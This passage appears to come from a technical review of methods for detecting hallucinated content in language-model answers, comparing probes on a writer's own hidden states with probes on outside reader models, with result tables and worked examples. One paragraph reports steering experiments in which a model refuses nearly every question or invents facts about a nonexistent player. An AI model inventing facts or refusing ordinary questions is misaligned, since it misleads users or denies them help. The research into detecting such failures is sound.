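The documents change the state of "2019" a lot but hardly change the state of "flood", even though "flood" attends strongly to a token that did change. Suppose the answer had ended with "before the pandemic", which follows from the date, and the state of "pandemic" had changed by (2, 0). This is only half the change for "2019", so on its own it might look doubtful. But the network would receive a remainder of (0, 0), which means that the earlier date accounts for the whole change.

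With this subtraction, c only approximates the direct influence of the documents. Inside the reader, each attention head combines its own transformed versions of the states from the layer below, whereas the formula applies attention weights to differences between final states. The feature may help the classifier, but that has to be checked in the experiments.

### Smoothing the scores

People usually mark several neighbouring words as one fabricated span, whereas the raw scores jump up and down from token to token. The last step smooths them. Each token has an unknown label z_i, either 1 for fabricated or 0 for sound, and the method assigns a probability to every possible sequence of labels:

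P(z) ∝ Π_i φ_i(z_i) × Π_i ρ(z_i, z_{i+1})

The term φ_i is the raw score s_i if token i's label is 1 and 1 − s_i if it is 0. The term ρ is the constant p_stay when two neighbouring labels are the same and 1 − p_stay when they differ. The smoothed score for token i is the total probability of the label sequences in which that token is fabricated.

For token-level detection, p_stay is 0.993. Before taking the scores into account, this means that a run of equal labels is expected to last 1/(1 − 0.993), or about 143 tokens, which is close to the length of a whole answer in this data. If three tokens have raw scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, smoothing lowers the middle score to 0.11, because two label changes within three tokens are very unlikely when p_stay is this high.

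This smoothing suits long passages of unsupported advice, but it could erase a single wrong year in an otherwise correct sentence. The researchers acknowledge that it can merge separate errors and blur their boundaries. A lower value, or no smoothing, is probably better when the main concern is false dates and names. To score whole answers by their highest token score, the researchers use a value of 0.930, which implies runs of about 14 tokens.

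### Results and what each step adds

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on RAGTruth's question answering task with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B as readers. They used the official test set of 900 answers. With Qwen3, CORTEX had an average precision of 0.594 for single tokens and an AUC of 0.937. The next best method, RAGLens, scored 0.458 and 0.908. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

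The reader's surprise at each token was useless for detecting unsupported statements in this data, with an AUC of 0.469 (chance is 0.5) and an average precision of 0.05. This is probably because most of those statements are ordinary advice in fluent English, so their tokens are predictable.

The comparison between 0.594 and 0.458 isn't entirely fair, because only the first figure includes smoothing. An appendix applies the same smoothing to the two strongest alternatives, RAGLens and SAPLMA (a probe on hidden states from a single pass with the documents). The table shows average precision before and after smoothing with p_stay at 0.993. It includes a second dataset, HalluRAG, where GPT-4o labelled whole sentences in answers by Llama 2 and Mistral models.

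| Dataset and reader | SAPLMA | RAGLens | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.389 → 0.491 | 0.427 → 0.519 | 0.518 → 0.569 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3 8B | 0.418 → 0.508 | 0.458 → 0.507 | 0.534 → 0.594 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 0.403 → 0.497 | 0.424 → 0.526 | 0.486 → 0.547 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 → 0.753 | 0.573 → 0.715 | 0.731 → 0.769 |
| HalluRAG, Qwen3 8B | 0.658 → 0.713 | 0.638 → 0.767 | 0.725 → 0.752 |
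| HalluRAG, Mistral 7B | 0.619 → 0.713 | 0.560 → 0.742 | 0.686 → 0.730 |

Without smoothing, CORTEX is ahead in all six rows. With equal smoothing, its lead for Qwen3 on RAGTruth shrinks from 0.136 to 0.086, and RAGLens overtakes it in two of the three HalluRAG rows. HalluRAG labels entire sentences, so smoothing improves scores there more than finding the exact words does. RAGTruth is the better test of localisation, and CORTEX stays ahead there for all three readers, though only by about 0.02 for Mistral.

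Another table reports results for Qwen3 on RAGTruth with parts of the method removed. The change Δh alone gives an average precision of 0.473 and an AUC of 0.907. Adding the remainder c raises these to 0.534 and 0.916, and smoothing raises them to 0.594 and 0.937. Smoothing therefore improves average precision about as much as the correction for earlier tokens does, and any detector that scores single tokens could use it.

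For whole answers, the method's AUC on RAGTruth was between 0.891 and 0.908. On the question answering task, a detector based only on which model wrote each answer would have an AUC of about 0.73. The method's result is stronger evidence than the pooled score of the seven small readers because it covers one task and is well above this baseline. RAGLens scored between 0.881 and 0.901 on the same answers, so comparing the two passes helps more with finding the hallucinated words than with judging the whole answer.

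This evidence still mostly concerns text written by open-weight models. The paper treats every answer as if it came from a closed model, which is reasonable because the readers never have access to the writer. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only 140 of the 2,927 hallucinated spans in RAGTruth's question answering task, so a detector could miss all 140 and still have a high average precision.

### How much prior knowledge the subtraction removes

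For some details but not others, the subtraction cancels whatever the reader already had in its weights and leaves only the influence of the documents. This is valuable where it works, because the score then depends less on the gap between the reader's knowledge and the writer's.

The example below simplifies the hidden state to a single number, the reader's log-odds that a detail is right. This number is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the reader assigns to the detail being right. The probabilities in the example are invented.

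| Detail in the answer | Without documents | With documents | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, not in the documents | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Obscure, not in the documents | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Obscure, supported | 0.02 | 0.99 | 8.5 |
| Familiar, supported | 0.80 | 0.99 | 3.2 |
| Very familiar, supported | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Familiar, contradicted | 0.80 | 0.01 | −6.0 |

The subtraction works as intended for details that the documents don't mention, because familiar and obscure claims both get a change of zero. The detector can therefore flag a familiar claim even if it is true, as RAGTruth's labels require. Furumai and colleagues show an example in which the method gives high scores to sensible advice that the source passages don't contain.

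When the documents support a detail, they change the reader's state more if the reader gave that detail a low probability without them. If the fact is very familiar from training, the state changes little, much as it does for an unsupported claim. If the real hidden states behave like this, false alarms should be more common on well-known facts, and a larger reader might even produce more of them because it has learned more facts in training. The last row also shows that a contradiction can change the state a great deal, so the network can't rely on the size of the change alone and has to learn which directions of change indicate support.

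In a real model, the final hidden state of a token mainly serves to predict the next token, so part of Δh reflects how the documents change that prediction. Adding several hundred words to the prompt may also change the hidden states, even if the words are irrelevant.

The closest thing to a direct test of the subtraction is the comparison with SAPLMA, which uses the same kind of neural network on hidden states from the pass with documents. With Qwen3 and no smoothing, SAPLMA's average precision was 0.418, compared with 0.473 for Δh alone. The difference of 0.055 is a rough estimate of what subtraction adds, and the two methods may not use the same layer. A network that received both states without subtracting them would be a more informative test. If it did as well as Δh, the benefit would come from the second pass rather than from cancelling prior knowledge. Replacing the pass without documents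 with one that uses an unrelated document of the same length would show how much of the change depends on what the source states.

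## Whether a model reads its own text better than an outsider does

Most of the experiments so far compare outside readers with one another or with text classifiers, so they don't show how much a user loses without the writer's hidden states. For five open models, Obeso and colleagues found that outside readers typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of the model reading its own text. A few other experiments address the question more directly, and there are reasons to expect either the writer or an outsider to do better.

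Suppose a model writes that a little-known footballer was born in 1987. If it never learned his birth date and picked a plausible year, its hidden states may reflect that it had nothing to recall. An outside reader's hidden states can only reflect what the reader knows about the player. The two models often, but not always, lack the same facts, since a fact that is rare in one model's training data is probably rare in the other's.

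If the writer learned the wrong year in training, it has no uncertainty to record, and an outsider that learned the right year is better able to notice the error. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that supports both expectations. One group found that a model may encode the correct answer internally even when it gives a wrong one. Another found that a model's hidden states look the same whether it recalls a wrong fact or a right one. An outsider that knows no more than the writer might still do better if a small classifier can more easily tell sound text from fabricated text using the outsider's hidden states.

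### Finding where a fabrication starts

Gupta and Buscaldi compared a model reading its own answers with an outside model reading the same answers. Their detector labels each token as sound, as the first token of a fabricated span (the onset), or as a later token of that span. In the penicillin example, "193" would be the onset and the final "1" a later token. The detector joins the reading model's states from five attention layers and five feed-forward layers and passes them to a classifier trained for that model.

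They tried five classifiers. The simplest is a five-layer network that labels each token separately. The second, a BiLSTM, also takes in the tokens before and after. The third adds a conditional random field (CRF), which chooses the labels as a sequence. It learns, for example, that a token continuing a hallucinated span can't directly follow a sound token. The fourth adds an attention layer to this design, and the fifth replaces the BiLSTM with BERT, a small pretrained language model.

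In the first test, SmolLM2 1.7B answered factual questions, and three other models read its answers. The table shows the F1 for onsets. In the second column, random layers replace the selected ones.

| Classifier | SmolLM2 itself | SmolLM2 itself, random layers | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BiLSTM | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
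| BiLSTM-CRF | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BiLSTM-attention-CRF | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| BERT-CRF | 0.33 | – | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

With the selected layers, the outside readers beat SmolLM2's own states in 14 of 15 comparisons. Gemma 2 also had a higher average precision for onsets, 0.471 against SmolLM2's 0.362. The test set has 265 onsets, so a gap this large is probably not due to chance in which answers were tested. But when Gupta and Buscaldi used an earlier method based on attention statistics instead of these states, the scores were closer, at 0.407 against 0.371.

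The random layers raise SmolLM2's own F1 by 0.06 to 0.09, enough to overtake Qwen with all four classifiers tested, though Gemma 2 stays ahead. Gupta and Buscaldi didn't try random layers in the outside models, so those might have improved too. Still, some of the outside models' lead seems to come from a poor choice of layers in SmolLM2.

### A small model reading a larger one

Gupta and Buscaldi regard all three outside readers as more capable than SmolLM2, even though Qwen has slightly fewer parameters. An outsider could therefore succeed just because it is the better model. To test this, they reversed the arrangement and had SmolLM2 read answers by Mistral 7B from RAGTruth.

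| Classifier | Mistral itself, average precision | SmolLM2, average precision | Mistral itself, F1 | SmolLM2, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM-CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| BiLSTM-attention-CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| BERT-CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 | – | – |

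SmolLM2 has higher average precision with the three CRF classifiers, and Mistral does with the two simpler ones. The best score is 0.242 for the outsider and 0.221 for the model reading its own text. But the test answers contain only 57 onsets, so the standard error of each score is roughly 0.06, more than twice the difference. All the results also come from a single random seed.

F1 scores, which depend on the labels the classifiers assigned, are higher with Mistral's own states than with SmolLM2's in four of the five rows and equal in the fifth. The best classifier found 12 of the 57 onsets from Mistral's states and 11 from SmolLM2's.

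The training recipes differed as well. Gupta and Buscaldi scaled up the scores for the rare onset label before the CRF assigned labels, but they did this only for the outside readers, not when Mistral read its own text. This difference affects only the CRF classifiers, and SmolLM2 is ahead only with those, so the recipe may account for its lead. Gupta and Buscaldi also ran Mistral with its weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory, which may have degraded its hidden states slightly.

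Gemma 2 2B provides better evidence that a smaller outsider can do well. The plain BiLSTM found about 26 of the 57 onsets in Mistral's answers using Gemma's states, compared with about 14 using Mistral's own, and its precision was slightly higher with Gemma's. Gemma also had a higher F1 than Mistral with the next two classifiers in the table, but it did worse with the simplest and the most complex ones, so this result too depends on the classifier.

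Whether the outside readers had the source passages also matters. The first test had no passages because SmolLM2 answered from memory, but RAGTruth's labels depend on the retrieved passages. Gupta and Buscaldi say the outside readers observed the generated text, but not whether they also saw the passages. If only Mistral had them, SmolLM2 came close to Mistral without the evidence and must have relied on wording and plausibility. If neither had them, Mistral reread its text without the context it had when writing, so its hidden states weren't the original ones and the test was unfair to self-reading.

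The paper's title, *External Observers May See More Clearly*, is therefore stronger than its evidence. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary and don't claim that outsiders are better in general. Still, outside readers of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters found the start of fabricated spans far better than chance, and with several classifiers they did about as well as the writer's own states. The largest writer had 7 billion parameters and all the texts were answers to questions, so the result may not extend to long reports or much larger models.

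### Does a model know when it will be wrong?

Ashuach and colleagues looked for information that only the writer has. They assume that a hidden state has two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part contains what any model could extract from the question, such as its topic and the names in it. The private part contains facts about the model's own processing, such as whether it managed to recall the answer. The symbol ⊕ means the state combines the two. If the private part helps predict errors, a probe on the writer's states should predict them better than a probe on any other model's states.

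The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and later added Qwen3 32B. Each model read a question, and a linear probe used its hidden state at the last token to predict whether a particular model, the writer, would answer correctly. For the outside probes, they trained on another model's hidden states but still used the writer's right and wrong answers as labels.

On three sets of factual questions, the writer's own states had almost no advantage. Averaged over layers, the AUC of the self-reading probe was between 0.014 lower and 0.021 higher than that of the best outside probe. Only Gemma had a consistent lead, and its states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers. Its lead therefore probably reflects generally informative states rather than private knowledge. (Gemma was a weaker reader in the earlier test on separate claims.)

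The researchers suspected that this test hid the private signal. Any two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so an outsider's sense of its own knowledge is a good guide to the writer's. They tested the same probes again on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

On these questions, probes reading the writer's own states consistently beat outside probes for factual knowledge. The paper describes the advantage as about 5%, but that is a share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The lead in AUC, averaged over layers, was at most 0.034. The percentages also imply that outside probes scored only about 0.46 to 0.56 and self-reading probes about 0.48 to 0.57, so neither was much use. For mathematics, self-reading had no advantage even on these questions.

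The lead on factual questions appeared only from about layer 10 to 15 onward. This fits the idea that the lead comes from recalling facts, which other research locates in the middle layers. The pattern is reasonable evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model.

It is a poor measure of what a surrogate loses, though, because the selected questions are especially hard for an outsider. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, with these invented results:

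| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writer right | 60 | 10 |
| Writer wrong | 10 | 20 |

Suppose also that the reader's states show perfectly whether the reader knows the answer, and nothing else. Over all 100 questions, this predicts the writer's success with an AUC of 0.76. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the same signal is wrong every time, so the AUC is 0. Ashuach and colleagues select these questions to remove the reader's useful signal, but the selection also makes that signal misleading. The writer leads by only about 0.02 when questions are selected this way, which suggests that its private signal is weak, at least as far as simple probes on the question can detect.

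### Judging the answer as well as the question

The probes in that study never process an answer, whereas a surrogate does. The study therefore leaves out one of the outsider's main advantages, because a surrogate that has learned the footballer's birth year can use it only when the answer includes a year.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested both situations with two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They fine-tuned each model to say yes or no when asked whether an answer was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the score instead of probing hidden states. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but the models wrote paragraph-length answers.

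When the fine-tuned models could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama itself did, and it was also the better judge of its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, as it answers 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%.

Without the answers, Llama and Qwen were about equally good at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness, but the figures are weak support. Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. Two predictors that do no better than this rule will have similar scores even if one of them has private information.

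### Real errors and planted errors

Another line of research seems to favour self-reading. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports in a footnote, without figures, that a probe trained on a general set of errors detects a model's own errors less well than one trained on a set made for that model. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind in detail.

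The researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. Then they changed the prompt, for example by putting questions with wrong answers before the real one, and recorded which answers became false. The model-specific training set contained these errors and the answers that stayed correct. The general set paired each question with either the right answer or a false one that Mistral had generated on request. In tests on errors caused by the changed prompts, probes trained on the general set did worse than probes trained on the model-specific set for all three models.

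In both cases, however, the probe used the tested model's own hidden states. The experiment varied the training text and never tested an outside reader. It also changed several things at once, because the general set contained invented errors and ignored whether the model knew the answer. The result supports training on errors the writing model actually made. Someone using a surrogate can do this too, by collecting the closed model's answers and having them checked.

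Models often make different errors, which may even be a reason to use an outsider. The altered prompts in *HACK* included ordinary ones, such as a request for accurate answers, yet models still failed on 4% to 14% of the questions they had always answered correctly before, sometimes with high certainty. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. When two models both knew the answer to a question and at least one got it wrong, both got it wrong only 9% to 16% of the time. Simhi and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own detector. But the low overlap also means that a second model will often know the right answer and not make the same mistake, although they didn't test whether its hidden states would reveal the error.

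Experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues already showed the importance of real errors. Llama 2 13B wrote news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions from supplied sources, and annotators marked the unsupported parts. For comparison, the researchers used human-written text with planted errors. The summaries themselves had been edited, while for the other two tasks the researchers changed the source so that a correct text no longer matched it. The table shows the F1 for whole responses when Llama 2 13B read each kind of text.

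| Training errors | Test errors | Summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Planted | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Planted | Planted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural | Planted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| None (random guessing at the best rate) | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on planted errors did worse on natural ones in every task. For restaurant descriptions they did no better than guessing, and for conversation only slightly better. The gap seems to come at least partly from differences between the errors. If it came entirely from an internal state that a model has when it makes something up but not when it reads a person's text, probes trained on the model's own errors should do badly on planted errors in text it hadn't written. They worked well in two of the three tasks. The exception is the summaries,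 where the two sets of annotations followed different instructions.

In an early test of outside reading on natural errors, CH-Wang and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B and 70B read the 13B model's responses, with a new probe for each reader. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three models, so the 13B model's own internal states gave no clear advantage. However, all three models come from one family and had the source in the prompt.

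Natural errors by other models can also help train a detector. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen3 8B model on labelled answers from eight models, and others on answers from a single model each. In judging Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the model trained on all eight had an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the one trained only on Llama's. For Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 0.865 and 0.811. The pooled training set was about eight times as large, so the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. Either way, adding other models' answers didn't make the detector worse at judging Llama's or Gemma's. The owner of a surrogate can therefore add a few checked answers from the closed model to the published ones from open models.

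## When the writer knows more than the reader, and what a larger reader adds

In most of the comparisons so far, the reader had learned about as much as the writer. But the largest closed models have probably learned far more facts than any model that is convenient to run as a reader. The knowledge gap between writer and reader is the set of facts that the writer has learned and the reader hasn't.

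### Four kinds of statement

Each statement in an answer is either true or fabricated, and the reader model may or may not have learned the facts needed to judge it.

| | Reader has the facts | Reader lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|
| True | Penicillin, discovered in 1928: the detector should pass it. | An obscure footballer's real year of birth: the detector may flag it, which is a false alarm. |
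| Fabricated | Penicillin, discovered in 1931: the detector should flag it, but may miss an error that fits the reader's associations. | An invented year of birth for the same footballer: the detector may flag it, but for the same reason it would flag the real year. |

True statements that the reader doesn't recognise cause the most trouble. Suppose an answer contains 80 true details and 20 fabricated ones, and the detector flags every detail the reader doesn't recognise, including all 20 fabrications. If the reader recognises 70 of the true details, the detector raises 30 flags and 20 of them are right, a precision of 67%. If the true details are more obscure and the reader recognises only 60, precision falls to 20 out of 40, or 50%. Recall is 100% in both cases because the detector flags every fabrication.

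In general,

precision = rF / (rF + aT)

where F and T are the numbers of fabricated and true details, r is the share of the fabricated ones that the detector flags, and a is the share of the true ones that it flags. A more knowledgeable writer lowers precision in two ways. It states more obscure facts, which raises a, and it makes fewer mistakes, which lowers F. If the writer gets 95 of the 100 details right and the reader still recognises only 70, just 5 of the 30 flags are correct, or 17%.

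AUC shows little of this. If a detector gives only yes-or-no flags and catches every fabrication, its AUC is 1 − a/2. That is 0.94 in the first case, 0.88 in the second and 0.87 in the third, while precision falls from 67% to 50% to 17%. The small differences in AUC between writers in the five-model grid could therefore accompany large differences in the share of flags that are correct.

Real probes flag many correct answers to hard questions, though they don't flag everything unfamiliar. Obeso and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark on which the models got only 5.5% to 27.9% of their attempted answers right. They used their probes to stop a model's answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. By the paper's figures, the probes withheld 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the right ones. Each model was reading its own answers, so a difference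 in knowledge between two models can't explain these errors. Perhaps a model's hidden states are similar when it faintly remembers an obscure fact and when it guesses. An outside reader that never learned the fact has even less information for judging the answer.

### Errors that fit familiar associations

A reader that has learned a lot about a subject can still miss an error about it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but the model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, and that link is real.

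The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 short factual sentences. To test whether a wrong answer came from an association with the subject, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers. Other errors, such as a wrong guess about an unknown person's birthplace, counted as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

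The table shows the AUC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

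Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. Their way of sorting errors exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because unassociated errors by definition depend less on the subject than the average correct answer does, which should make them easier to tell apart from correct answers. But they also found the same division when they disturbed other parts of the computation, and the gap in AUC is large.

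These models were judging their own short answers. An outside reader might be better at detecting associated errors, because it may have learned the right birthplace or have different associations. The earlier result that two models seldom make the same mistake on questions they both know gives this some support. But if both models learned from web pages that link Obama with Chicago, they may share the error, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with a surrogate.

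### What a reader can use without the fact

The page-view count in the last row of that table uses no language model, yet it separated unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes did. Among the least-viewed subjects, only 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Doubting everything an 8-billion-parameter model writes about obscure people is therefore a very good rule.

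A probe trained on such text could easily learn this rule, but the rule would work poorly on a writer that gets half of its obscure facts right. Retraining the probe on labeled text from the better writer could make it flag obscure statements less often, but couldn't enable it to distinguish the false ones from the true ones.

Hidden states do contain a signal of whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If the model got at least two facts about an item right, the item counted as known. If it got them all wrong, the item counted as unknown, and the researchers dropped the cases in between. Then they used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden state at the last token of each name into features, and scored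 every feature by

separation = share of unknown items on which it is active − share of known items on which it is active

or the reverse for features that mark known items. The best features worked for all four kinds of item and came from the middle layers. They also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused to answer nearly every question. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

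These features could help a surrogate because they respond to the name in the text, whoever wrote it. They also had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was, so they give the probe information that surprise doesn't. But they respond to the name rather than to what the text says about the person, so a probe that relies on them could miss a false claim about a famous person or flag a correct claim about an obscure one.

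The "unknown" feature also responded to some implausible combinations of familiar words, such as "20 Angry Men", altered from the film title *12 Angry Men*, and a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The reader must have learned the real title, but it doesn't need a list of everything that isn't a Beatles song, which is useful because no model can learn every false statement in advance. How far the response extends beyond names is less clear. Crediting a real scientist with someone else's discovery also combines two familiar names, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are hard to detect when the scientist and the discovery are closely associated.

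A small model can also detect where it lacks a definite fact. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, compare "Vänern is", which could continue in many ways, with "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right answer. A model can be uncertain about the next word in both cases, but more knowledge would remove the uncertainty only in the second.

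To get labels for this difference, the researchers ran LLaMA 65B over Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 7B to predict whether the larger model would be nearly certain of the next token or about as unsure as the smaller one. A probe could predict this fairly well by copying the smaller model's own uncertainty, so they also trained separate probes on tokens where that uncertainty fell within a narrow range, such as an entropy between 2 and 3. The AUC was above 0.9 on new Wikipedia text and above 0.8 on other material such as code.

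Ahdritz and colleagues made this version of the task easier by leaving out cases in which the larger model was only moderately certain. The larger model's confidence also doesn't prove that a claim is true. Still, a surrogate could use such a signal to separate claims that need looking up from claims that look wrong, which a single fabrication score mixes together. The signal wouldn't show whether the writer had filled in the right country.

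There is much less evidence about inconsistencies within an answer. If a biography gives a birth year of 1950 and a graduation year of 1948, a reader can spot the problem without knowing anything about the person. None of the experiments isolates this cue. It may also be absent, because errors in one answer often support one another. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, cites earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model makes one mistake and then builds an elaborate false explanation around it. A biography about the wrong person can also be consistent. Methods that split an answer into separate claims miss any inconsistencies between them.

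The wording of a text probably helps a reader detect hallucinations, but the evidence is indirect. In the GPT-3.5 biographies, a crude rule that flags every noun and number would do about as well as surprise measured with the best reader. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a chat version of Gemma that was active on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The feature's activation just before the model answered a question predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. This feature might help a reader notice hedged statements, but a confident invention contains no such phrase. To measure the effect of wording, one could replace every name and date in a set of answers with another of the same kind and test how well a probe still predicts the original labels.

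### Facts newer than the reader's training data

Even a very large reader lacks facts that appeared after its training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

| Model | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

All of these songs exist, so a detector that relied on the "unknown" feature would wrongly flag more than half of them. The songs it didn't flag may have titles that resemble older ones, or their titles may have appeared in the training data for another reason. The larger Gemma model did no better on the "unknown" feature than the smaller one, which is expected because neither could have learned about these songs.

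Changed facts are potentially worse than new names. Suppose a football club appointed a new manager last month, and the writer names him correctly because it has newer training data or web search. The reader learned that somebody else manages the club, which contradicts the true statement, so the detector may flag it. If another writer names the old manager, the statement is out of date but agrees with what the reader learned, so the detector is likely to pass it. Both errors would become more common as the reader's training data gets older, even if the writer and the probe stay the same.

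New labels can help the probe adjust to unfamiliar names, but they don't update the facts in the reader. The owner can replace the reader with a newer model and train a new probe, or put current documents in the prompt. The owner can also treat any statement about recent events as unchecked, whatever its score, which would at least stop users from taking a low score as confirmation.

### Why larger writers are harder to check

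Obeso and colleagues found that every probe in their grid did worse on text by larger writers, and they suggest the knowledge gap as the explanation. This is plausible, and the size of the effect fits. In the example with 80 true details, the reader would have to fail to recognise only about five more of them for AUC to drop by 0.03. But a knowledge gap can't explain why the largest reader also did worse on its own text.

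Han and colleagues' results on separate claims are also mixed. The 3-billion-parameter reader scored steadily lower as the writer got larger, as expected from a knowledge gap. But the 8-billion-parameter reader scored best on claims by the largest writer, even though the gap should have lowered its score most there.

Larger writers may also make subtler errors. A small model might invent a whole article, while a large one cites a real article with the wrong year. According to Cheang and colleagues, associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least-viewed subjects, but 29% on the most-viewed. If a larger writer is familiar with more subjects, more of its errors should be associated, and these are harder to detect. If a detector has an AUC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, its overall AUC would fall from 0.93 to 0.86 as the associated share rises from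 1% to 29%. That drop is more than enough to explain the grid, although no one has measured how the associated share changes with the size of the writer.

Labelling errors are another possible explanation, even if the reader and the kind of error stay the same. In Obeso and colleagues' test of their annotator, Claude labelled 15.8% of true details as fabricated. A better writer makes fewer real errors, so these mislabelled details make up a larger share of the details labelled fabricated. The table extends the earlier calculation for a perfect detector, assuming that Claude catches every real error and that its false alarms are random.

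| Share of details that are really fabricated | Measured AUC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.71 |

So even a detector that knew everything would appear to get worse as the writer got better. This could explain why the largest reader did worse on its own text. The real effect is probably smaller than in the table, because the false alarms are unlikely to be random.

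The wrong labels may well fall mostly on obscure facts, because Claude is instructed not to guess about these. If so, a small reader that also flags obscure facts would match the wrong labels and score too high, while a large reader that correctly passes them would lose points. Wrong labels of this kind would hide part of a large reader's advantage, so they can't explain why larger readers did better in the grid.

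Most likely, the knowledge gap explains some of the drop and the other causes explain the rest. The published results don't show how much each contributes.

### How to separate the explanations

Before scoring the reader's detector, the researchers could test which facts the reader knows. For each date or name in the answers, they would repeatedly ask the reader a direct question, such as what year the footballer was born. A fact would count as known if the reader always answers correctly and unknown if it never does, and they would set aside anything in between. A fabricated detail would count as known if the reader can give the correct one.

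Simhi and colleagues sort questions in much this way in *HACK* and check the result by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to push the model toward the right answer. This should work only if the model has stored the answer. Steering reduced errors by as much as 22% on questions whose answers the model had stored, and by less than 8% on the others. The sorting is imperfect, but it seems to separate two kinds of case.

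With the details sorted, the explanations make different predictions about what happens when the writer gets larger.

| Explanation | AUC on facts the reader knows | AUC on facts the reader doesn't know | After people correct the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Stays level | Low for every writer, with more true details in this group when the writer is larger | The overall drop remains |
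| Subtler errors | Falls, because fabricated details get lower scores | May also fall | The overall drop remains |
| Wrong labels | Falls | Falls | The overall drop shrinks or disappears |

As an easier first check on the labels, researchers could leave out every detail that Claude labelled "insufficient information" and see whether text from larger writers is still harder to check. This would remove many of the doubtful labels, but also some details that the writer did invent, so people would still need to recheck a sample.

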